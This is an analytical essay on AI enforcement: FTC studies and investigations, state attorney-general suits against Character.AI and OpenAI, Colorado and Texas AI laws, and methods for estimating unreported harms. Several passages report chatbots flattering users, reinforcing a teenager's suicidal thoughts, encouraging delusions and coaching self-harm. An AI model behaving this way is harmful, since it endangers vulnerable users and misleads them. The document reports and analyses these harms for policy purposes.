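American agencies can also study an industry without accusing anyone. In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written answers for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose.

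The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve chatbot characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. A parent suing over one child's death could obtain some of this from one company through the courts. The FTC could require all seven to answer similar questions, so its staff could compare the answers and see, for instance, whether one company tests far less than the others.

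Others had raised the subject before the agency acted. Several families had sued chatbot companies over teenagers' deaths, and weeks earlier Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

The inquiry had produced no publicly known report by early December 2026, 15 months after it began, which is not unusually slow. The FTC (2025) took about a year to complete a similar study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and nearly four years to complete one of social media and video services. Some of the seven companies have changed their products. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and cited questions from regulators as one reason. But it was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so it is hard to say how much the inquiry contributed.

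The FTC has since opened a separate investigation that could lead to a case. It began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed on September 30 that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

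The FTC's main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices whether or not the model involved was on sale, so the FTC does not have to resolve the EU's argument about testing. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their documents show. But a company that made no promises and harmed no consumers might face little risk under this law, even after a serious escape.

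### The Apple Card investigation

An agency can open an investigation in response to a public accusation. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, New York's Department of Financial Services announced that it would investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits.

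One couple's experience could not show whether the bank discriminated against women, because spouses can have very different credit histories. The department therefore obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and used statistical analysis to compare the results for men and women with similar credit characteristics. It also read internal documents, interviewed witnesses and looked into individual complaints.

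A data set this large can reveal very small differences. If half the applicants were women and the bank approved about half of each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap in approval rates above about 0.3 percentage points. Complainants could not have assembled this data, and outside researchers would have needed the bank's permission.

In March 2021 the department reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women, whether intentional or through disparate impact. The bank could give lawful reasons, such as income, debt and credit history, for the decisions that customers had complained about. Lenders assess applicants individually, and someone who has mostly used a spouse's card may have a more limited credit history, but many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure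 to explain its decisions clearly.

Women and men may still have received different limits on average. If women in the pool had lower incomes, a comparison of people with similar incomes would not count the resulting difference in limits as bias. The department was answering the legal question, and anti-discrimination law generally allows lenders to use income. Someone who thinks lending should not reproduce existing inequalities could accept the report's numbers and still object to the result.

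The accusation of discrimination was a false alarm, and it occupied the department for about 16 months. But the investigation also identified poor explanations as a real fault, and it gave the public an answer that neither the bank's denials nor the couples' stories could have provided. If the department had closed the case privately, the suspicion would have remained. It makes more sense to count a published negative finding of this quality as a useful answer than as a false alarm, at least when the accusation concerns a product that hundreds of thousands of people have applied for.

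The answer covered only the department's question. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million in total over other problems with the card. These included mishandling customers' disputes about charges, which a regression on credit limits would not have detected.

The choice of target is also a concern. Heinemeier Hansson and Wozniak were famous in the technology industry, and their posts spread quickly. A woman with the same complaint about a small lender would probably have received a form letter. An agency that follows public attention will examine popular products thoroughly and may never hear about an obscure tool that treats people worse.

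### Discretion, staffing and politics

The best argument for letting agencies choose their own cases is that they can compare problems. A complainant knows about one decision, while an agency can weigh an unexplained credit limit against a chatbot that endangers children and assign its staff to the more serious one. It can also build expertise and return to the same company. A duty to investigate every complaint would greatly limit its ability to do these things, especially if most complaints concerned minor matters.

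The argument for letting agencies investigate without a complaint assumes that they have enough people who understand the technology. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in 2026. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Forty specialists could examine a few models closely, but they would struggle to watch every important developer at once. National authorities may be weaker still. New York City's consumer department had broad discretion and used it to look less hard, finding one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17.

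Small teams also depend more on the companies they oversee. This can lead to capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the industry's interests. No public evidence shows that this has happened at the AI Office. But Virkkunen's explanation for leaving some developers out of the first requests is consistent with the Office either already having good answers from them or having become too comfortable with them. Outsiders cannot tell which because the talks are confidential.

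Hiring outside experts helps only partly. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider in the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but the people who know most about testing advanced models often learned by working with the companies that make them.

Political leaders can influence an agency's choices too. All three commissioners who approved the chatbot inquiry were Republicans, because President Trump had removed the two Democrats that March, and the chairman referred to "the Trump-Vance FTC" in the announcement. Protecting children has support in both parties, so the inquiry might well have happened anyway. The agency's proposed policy statement on political bias, on which it requested comments in July 2026, is more contentious, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*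 (2026). Users may reasonably want to know if a chatbot's answers are slanted, but an administration could also use such a policy to pressure companies whose products generate criticism of it.

An agency can drop a case for political reasons, just as it can start one. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order after the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of such cases. Two Republican commissioners had argued from the start that the case was legally weak, so politics may be only part of the explanation. The FTC Act gives consumers no right to sue, so those who disagreed with the cancellation would have had to turn to state law, and often to their state's attorney general.

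## What is gained and lost when only an attorney general can enforce?

An attorney general can demand a company's internal documents before suing, and can act for people who don't know that software has harmed them. When nobody else can enforce a law, companies also have only one enforcer to satisfy. But the law depends on a single office's budget, priorities and promises. In Colorado in 2026, an agreement that bound one official was enough to suspend the state's AI law.

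### The office and its powers

A state's attorney general is usually its chief lawyer and its main enforcer of consumer protection law. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. In the others, the governor, the legislature or the highest court chooses one.

Before anyone files a lawsuit, most attorneys general can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. The attorney general doesn't have to prove a violation first, though the company can ask a judge to narrow the demand or set it aside. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday was more than two years old when the judge ordered the company to name the customers that had switched on certain AI features. An attorney general investigating Workday could have asked for that list at the start.

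Attorneys general don't need an AI statute, because the states' general laws against unfair and deceptive practices apply to any product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's commentary *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* puts it this way: "No law has an AI exemption." If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children when it knows otherwise, the claim is as deceptive as a false claim about a car seat.

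In 2024, Texas used its general law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general thought the figure was probably wrong. Pieces denied this but agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers about the product's risks. A patient would have had little chance of noticing the problem, let alone checking the figure.

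In 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender whose underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing. No applicant could have detected a disparity between groups from her own result.

General consumer law fits hiring software less well. A deception case needs a misleading statement or omission, and vendors make most of their promises to employers, not applicants. An attorney general could argue that scoring people in secret is unfair, but a court might disagree. Colorado and Texas have therefore written rules specifically for AI.

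### Colorado and Texas

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. From January 1, 2027, an employer that uses such software must notify applicants. If the employer rejects an applicant, it must describe the software's role within 30 days. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, correct wrong data, and request a human review. The employer has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

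That information could help her a good deal, because she could use the tool's name to prepare a lawsuit under Colorado's existing discrimination law, which the Act leaves in place. But she can't sue the employer for never sending the explanation. A breach of the Act counts as a deceptive trade practice, and consumers and local district attorneys in Colorado can normally take those to court. The Act, however, makes its disclosure rules enforceable "exclusively" by the attorney general.

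Texas requires less of private companies. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) mainly bans certain intentional acts, including discrimination and encouraging suicide, violence or crime. The table's maximum penalty for Colorado comes from Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

| | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|
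| In force from | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions afterwards |
| Time to cure a breach | 60 days, until 2030 | 60 days, with no end date |
| Exception for knowing or repeated breaches | Yes | No |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $20,000 | $10,000–12,000 if curable, $80,000–200,000 if not |
| Penalty for continuing violations | No separate daily rate | $2,000–40,000 a day |
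| Private lawsuit under the law | No | No |

In both states, the attorney general must normally tell a company about a breach and give it 60 days to cure (fix) it before suing. The Texas law requires the company to document the cure and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Colorado's law doesn't define a cure. An employer might reject 5,000 applicants without explanations, then start sending explanations to new applicants within 60 days of a warning. The Act doesn't make clear whether the employer must also write to the first 5,000.

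A cure period makes sense when the rules are new and many breaches are honest mistakes. The company fixes the problem in two months, and a small public office avoids a lawsuit that might take years. But a company that expects a warning has little financial reason to comply before it arrives. Colorado's exception for knowing and repeated breaches reduces this problem, although the attorney general has to show that the company knew. Texas gives 60 days' notice even to a company that intended to discriminate.

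Under another unusual provision of the Texas law, a company can't be found liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. The aim is presumably to encourage companies to look for faults. But read literally, the law could let a company use a researcher's flaw report as a defence against the attorney general. A court might also require the company to have fixed the fault, but the text includes no such requirement.

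Each January from 2028, Colorado's attorney general must publish a report on how many companies the office sued, how many it gave time to fix violations, and how many missed the deadline. But the subsection requiring these reports expires on January 1, 2030, so the legislature may receive only two.

Exclusive enforcement also stops other public lawyers from suing. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used AI to turn photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. He could because California lets the lawyers of its largest cities enforce the state's unfair competition law. Texas's AI law gives cities no such role and overrides any local rules on AI, so Dallas couldn't pass its own version of New York City's hiring law.

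In return, companies get more consistency. Colorado's attorney general can write rules on what it means for software to "materially influence" a decision, and the same office decides whom to pursue under them. A company that follows the rules doesn't have to worry that a private plaintiff will persuade a judge to read the Act differently.

### The agreement that suspended a law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explains that xAI thought the law would force developers to make their models' outputs conform to the state's views, violating the constitutional protection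 of free speech.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause xAI's lawsuit over the state's AI law. According to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026), he also said he did "not intend to enforce" the law, or any replacement, until his office had finished writing rules.

A magistrate judge made the central terms binding on April 27. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) says that under the order, Weiser would not enforce the 2024 law or investigate alleged violations until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that violations before that date would also be safe from later penalties. xAI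 had not yet filed its request, and the order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave it until 28 days after the state adopted final rules to do so. No judge had ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

Weiser had a reasonable case for waiting. Legislators were considering a replacement, which the governor signed on May 14, and enforcing the existing law in the meantime would have been wasteful. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told StateScoop that the delay could harm people already subject to decisions made using opaque systems.

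The 2024 law also let only the attorney general enforce it. If it had let individuals sue, Weiser's promise not to enforce it would not have bound them, and a rejected applicant could have sued from June 30. Most of the replacement, including the repeal of the 2024 law, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so the old duties arguably applied to companies for the second half of 2026, although Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented". Whether they applied has had little practical importance, since the attorney general had agreed not to enforce them.

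Private enforcement can make a law harder to challenge before it affects anyone. In 2021 Texas left enforcement of an abortion ban entirely to private lawsuits, and the US Supreme Court largely prevented clinics from challenging it in advance, partly because there was almost no official for them to sue. A law that only an attorney general enforces is easier to challenge early, which is useful if the law turns out to be unconstitutional but also makes a sound law easier to stop.

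Accounts differ on whether the order also covers Colorado's new Act. LawFuel says it does, while McDermott describes an order about the 2024 law. If LawFuel is right and the rules become final at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file, and the attorney general will have to wait to enforce the Act until two weeks after a ruling that could take months. The new Act may also end the dispute, because it drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes. But McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new Act too.

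Enforcement may be lenient at first. In October, Weiser's office said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a statement binds nobody. This is a good objection, and consumers could raise it too. Weiser's second and final term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how strictly to apply the Act.

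### Who told the states about Character.AI?

The best-known state investigation of an AI company began with the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and her complaint quoted the conversations.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states, including Illinois, began investigating after a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit. The lawsuit alleged that the chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The states identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. This is a weaker finding than a court judgment, but it covers more than one boy's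 death.

In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle their private lawsuits against Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. The terms were confidential, and there was no trial at which Character.AI's internal evidence might have become public. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, which made state enforcement more important. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company. Governments can continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, although they can't collect money judgments in the usual way. Most of the users were not in court. The creditors mainly want a high sale price, and a buyer might pay more for a service that comes with its users' private conversations.

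On October 14, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and users' data in any sale. They pointed out that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a new owner could lift the restrictions. By November, 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

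A buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The states seem to have obtained much of what they wanted for children and less for adults, though the company may have had other reasons to exclude the children's data.

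Garcia could supply the first evidence because she could read the chatbot's messages. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no comparable record, so attorneys general who wait for victims to sue will learn about harmful chatbots much sooner than about biased scoring.

### The states and OpenAI

The first state lawsuit against OpenAI also cited harms that others had made public. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents had sued OpenAI in August 2025. The complaint also cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

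Florida's suit goes well beyond these cases. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing a product it knew to be unsafe and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. It also asks the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The state relies mostly on its general law against deceptive practices and on older doctrines such as negligence and public nuisance.

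Later that month, a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). The subpoena's subjects include minors and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong). Coalitions of attorneys general had already written to AI companies about both subjects in 2025. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

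A joint investigation lets states with small offices share the cost of reading a large company's documents. Investigators can also learn things that a single family's lawsuit might never uncover, such as how often the company found in its own tests that a model encouraged delusions, and what managers did with the results.

On October 14, Arizona sued OpenAI too. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, accuses the company of deceptive practices and of putting minors at risk (Filips, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, 2026). Seven other states sued at about the same time. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI says it has built protections for children (Associated Press, *States sue AI giant OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered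 safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

By then, families had been suing OpenAI over ChatGPT for more than a year, so the states were probably following up on harms that were already known. If the law had kept those families out of court, the states might well have started later.

### What privacy law suggests about private lawsuits

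Laws on biometric data allow a rough comparison of enforcement by private lawsuit and enforcement by an attorney general. Illinois has let individuals sue since 2008. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Private plaintiffs have filed well over 1,000 lawsuits under the Illinois law. Texas filed the first lawsuit under its own law in February 2022, 13 years after passing it. The state sued Meta over Facebook's photo-tagging feature. Illinois users had sued over the same feature in 2015.

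Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice the $650 million it had paid to settle the Illinois case. But the Texas money went to the state, while Illinois users who filed a claim received about $400 each. Texas also benefited from suing after private lawyers had spent years showing that such a case could succeed.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much good a law does. Many of the Illinois cases were against employers that used fingerprint clocks without the required paperwork but apparently caused no other harm. Attorneys general also resolve many matters without a lawsuit. Only Oregon's attorney general can enforce the state's 2024 privacy law. In the law's first six months, the office received 110 complaints and opened and closed 21 matters, largely through letters asking companies to fix problems or answer questions.

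Still, a 13-year gap is hard to explain by private letters alone. Companies were collecting biometric data in Texas throughout that time, and residents couldn't sue under the law themselves.

### The dispute over private rights of action

Businesses object most to the pressure to settle. Suppose a vendor has scored 500,000 applicants without a required notice, and a statute lets each claim $1,000. Losing a class action would cost the vendor $500 million, which might bankrupt it. Even if it is 95 percent sure it would win, its expected loss is $25 million. It would probably pay $10 million to end the case even if it had done nothing wrong.

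The lawyers who bring such cases also have a financial interest in them. In the Illinois Facebook case, they received $97.5 million. Lawyers paid from the settlement tend to prefer violations that are easy to prove and affect many people, such as a missing notice, over a subtle bias that would take years of expert analysis to prove. The same problem can arise in public enforcement. Texas, for example, hired private law firms for its case against Meta.

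Another worry is that judges will interpret the same law differently, as happened when federal courts disagreed about credit card receipts. Appeals can settle such disagreements, but they take years, and companies have to design their products in the meantime. Exclusive enforcement by an attorney general reduces the problem within a state but does little about differences between states, so a company that operates nationally may still have to satisfy 50 attorneys general.

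The main argument against leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone is that public offices are small. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the Colorado legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 to implement SB 26-189, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee. The Act will be in force for only half that year, and the office already has consumer protection lawyers, but two extra days of staff time a week is little for a state where thousands of employers may use such software. Private lawyers cost the state almost nothing until they file a case, and they can work on many cases at once.

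An attorney general who needs votes also has a reason to sue over a famous chatbot rather than a tenant-screening tool. Weiser was running for governor when he agreed not to enforce the 2024 law, and the eight states sued OpenAI three weeks before the midterm elections, though neither fact shows that politics decided anything.

Supporters of private lawsuits also argue that they can compensate victims. Under its AI law, Texas can seek penalties, an injunction and its own costs, none of which pays the person who lost a job or a loan. A victim could still sue under another law, such as one against discrimination, but she would have to meet that law's requirements. If the company's only breach was to withhold a notice, she may have no other law to sue under.

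Many of these objections concern how large the award is and who gets it, so they apply less to lawsuits that ask only for an injunction. A person who could make an employer send the missing explanations, but could not claim $1,000 for each one, would put much less pressure on the employer to settle. She would also have trouble finding a lawyer unless the statute made a losing employer pay her legal fees.

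California has tried another compromise in employment law. Under its Private Attorneys General Act, a worker who wants to sue over certain violations must first notify the state labour agency, which can take over the case. If the agency does not act, the worker can sue for penalties on behalf of herself and her colleagues, and the state receives most of the money. Business groups complain that this law also produces cases driven by fees, and in 2024 the legislature reduced the penalties for employers that try to comply. But workers can still enforce the law when officials lack the time or the will to do so, whereas a resident of Colorado or Texas whose attorney general ignores a breach of the state's AI law can't enforce it herself.

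## How many AI failures go unreported, and whose?

Nobody knows how many AI failures go unreported, because nobody has counted the failures. In older complaint systems, such as those for drug side effects and fraud, most problems never reach an authority, and some communities report a far smaller share of their problems than others. The evidence on AI is mainly counts of reports, which are hard to interpret on their own. For example, New York City received two complaints about hiring software in two years, which could mean that employers nearly always obeyed the law or that hardly anyone complained when they didn't.

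The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm people report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count mixes all three. If a chatbot's use doubles in a year while its failure rate halves, the number of failures stays the same. But if press coverage also makes users three times as likely to report a failure, reports will triple and the product will seem much more dangerous.

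### Where reports get lost

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a failure must pass to enter a public incident database. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for a case in which a faulty hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people.

| Filter | What has to happen | Cases left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The applicant notices that something went wrong | 200 |
| Attribution | She connects it with software | 50 |
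| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 25 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 5 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 2 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 1 |

An authority that takes complaints has similar filters. New York's hotline did not reliably capture complaints, and a job applicant's complaint in Texas may be out of scope.

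The losses multiply, so improving one filter has a limited effect. A simpler complaint form, for example, mainly helps with disclosure. If all 25 people with records reported their cases, and the later filters worked as before, the database would have five entries instead of one. The other 995 cases would still be missing, most of them because they dropped out before anyone had a complaint to make. The entries are also unrepresentative, because some kinds of failure pass through the filters more easily than others.

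### Estimating silence from repeat reports

Researchers can sometimes estimate how readily people report a problem without knowing how many problems there are. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) does this for damaged and dangerous street trees in New York, which residents report through 311.

The city does not know when a branch fell, and some fallen branches are never reported. But once one person has reported a branch, the city knows that it exists, and any further reports show how often passers-by report it. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the duplicate reports that came in after the first one, stopping when the city inspected or repaired the tree, or 100 days after the first report.

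Suppose inspectors reach three fallen branches 5, 10 and 15 days after each is first reported. Over those 30 days combined, the city receives 6 duplicate reports, or 0.2 per branch per day. If people report at the same rate before the first report as after it, the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 days.

The same rate gives the share of problems that nobody reports. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that nobody reports a problem is e^(−rate × days), where days is how long the problem lasts. At 0.2 reports a day, a branch removed after 5 days has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in the city's records. At 0.1 a day, the chance is 61 percent.

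The method relies on several assumptions:

- People report independently of one another. Liu and colleagues used anonymised caller details to remove repeat reports by the same person.
- The first report does not change how likely others are to report. This would fail if the city put up a sign saying that it knew about the branch.
- The agency records which reports concern the same problem.

The data also contained more incidents with a single report than a steady rate would produce. To account for this, the researchers assumed that some incidents could never receive a duplicate report, and their model put about 66 percent of incidents in that group. Those incidents have no duplicates from which to estimate how long they went unreported, so the estimated delays come from the other third. The results were similar without this adjustment.

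They applied the method to 223,416 requests that the public made between June 2017 and June 2020. The table gives the estimated average delay before the first report for average-sized trees in two boroughs.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

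People reported the same kind of tree problem about twice as fast in Manhattan as in Queens, and some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in denser neighbourhoods, which makes sense because more people would pass a given tree. It was also faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, even after the researchers accounted for density.

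The researchers could check their estimates against Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city around noon on August 4, 2020, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 when they grouped incidents by predicted delay, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore good for comparing neighbourhoods and types of problem, but poor at estimating how long a particular branch had been on the ground.

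Raw counts would have misled an official trying to judge which neighbourhoods were quick to complain, because those that reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree.

### Cold buildings and silent tenants

In an earlier study of the same hotline, *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) tried to predict which apartment buildings would have illegal failures of heating or hot water, then checked whether anyone in those buildings had complained. They trained a model on violations from 2013 to 2016, using features such as a building's age, value, ownership and boiler, and applied it to about 140,000 buildings for the winter of 2016–17.

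In 19,317 buildings (13.8 percent), the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. In another 7,498 (5.4 percent), somebody complained although the model predicted no violation. Neighbourhoods where many predicted violations drew no complaint had higher unemployment, more residents with limited English and a larger minority population. Those with many unexpected complaints had higher rents and incomes, and more elderly and highly educated residents.

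The 13.8 percent is a poor estimate of how many cold buildings went unreported. The model was only 75 percent accurate. It predicted violations in about 34,000 buildings, or 24 percent of the total, although the city had issued violations to only about 5 percent in the training period. Many of the flagged buildings where no tenant had complained probably had working boilers. The model may also have missed some cold buildings. City inspectors find many heating violations because a tenant has complained, so the model may have learned to expect few violations in the kinds of building where tenants rarely complain.

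The comparison between neighbourhoods is more convincing, because Liu and colleagues used a different method on a different problem and also found more reporting in richer and better-educated areas. But they found slightly faster reporting where more residents were Hispanic, whereas Kontokosta and colleagues found that under-reporting areas had larger minority populations, in which they included Hispanic residents.

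Neither method would transfer easily to hiring software. The 2017 approach needs records of past violations to predict new ones, and hardly any such records exist. Duplicate reports reveal little about private problems. Liu and colleagues give the example of bed bugs in an apartment, where the few people who might report the problem are likely to talk to each other. A rejected applicant's score is at least as private, since she may be the only person outside the company with a reason to ask about it.

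A fault in a popular chatbot is more like a fallen branch, because thousands of people can encounter it separately. Liu and colleagues suggest software bugs as another use for their method, and a developer that grouped reports of the same fault could try it. The developer would also know when it had released a faulty update, much as New York knew when the storm arrived, so it could measure the reporting delay directly. But users share strange chatbot answers on social media, so reports would arrive in bursts, and people would seem quicker to report than they were before anyone posted about the fault.

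### Drug side effects and fraud

Researchers have better evidence about older complaint systems because they have found ways to count the problems directly. In medicine, they can search hospital or general practice records for harmful reactions to drugs and check how many of them doctors reported to the authorities. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

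In the middle half of the estimates, under-reporting ranged from 82 to 98 percent, so 100 reports could imply anywhere from about 560 reactions to 5,000. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent. But staff at one Australian centre had reported nearly 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions, so low rates are not inevitable.

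Most of these potential reporters were health professionals, who know what a side effect is and where to report it. People harmed by AI usually lack the equivalent knowledge, but they may have more reason to report. Someone who has lost money or a job has a personal grievance, while a patient's doctor may have little reason to fill in a form. The 94 percent figure is therefore a reason for caution about voluntary reporting in general, but it is not an estimate of how many AI failures go unreported.

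Fraud is a closer comparison, because the victims themselves have to complain. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that victims complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45 percent of instances. They complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a private network that handles consumer complaints, in only about 5 percent. Most of the other complaints presumably went to the seller or the victim's bank. If users of AI systems behave similarly, companies will receive far more complaints than regulators do.

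A survey can count only the frauds that people recognise. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, FTC economist Devesh Raval avoided this problem by studying four enforcement cases in which the authorities had already identified the victims. He compared the victims with the people who had complained about the same companies. In every case, complaints were "several orders of magnitude" fewer than victims, which implies a complaint rate far below 5 percent. Part of the gap may come from people who never realised that a company had cheated them. They would appear in the company's records but not in Anderson's surveys, and they are the victims most like the applicant who doesn't know that software scored her.

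In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval later extended the comparison to nine cases, using the demographics of victims' and complainants' zip codes. The advocacy group Consumer Action quotes the main result in *New report* (2018): relative to how often they were victims, people in heavily Black areas were 44 percent less likely to complain, and those in heavily Hispanic areas were 36 percent less likely.

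*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019), another of his papers, found more complaints per person in heavily Black communities than elsewhere. Both results can be true if those communities suffer much more fraud. Suppose residents of one area are twice as likely to be defrauded as residents of another, and 44 percent less likely to complain when it happens. The first area will produce 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 times as many complaints per person. An official who looked only at the complaints would see a 12 percent difference and miss that fraud was twice as common.

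The pattern also depends on where people complain. Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received complaints at much higher rates from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureau did. So a regulator can't assume that the people who complain to it resemble those who complain to another agency, let alone the public.

### What Americans told the FTC about ChatGPT

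After a records request from *WIRED*, the FTC released 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, dating from January 2023 to August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. At least seven alleged serious psychological harm, including delusions and paranoia.

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes a separate release of 93 complaints from about one year, which probably overlaps with the 200. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If 18 percent of them were in the United States, the share Mengesha and colleagues use, then the 93 complaints to the FTC amount to about one for every 1.4 million weekly American users.

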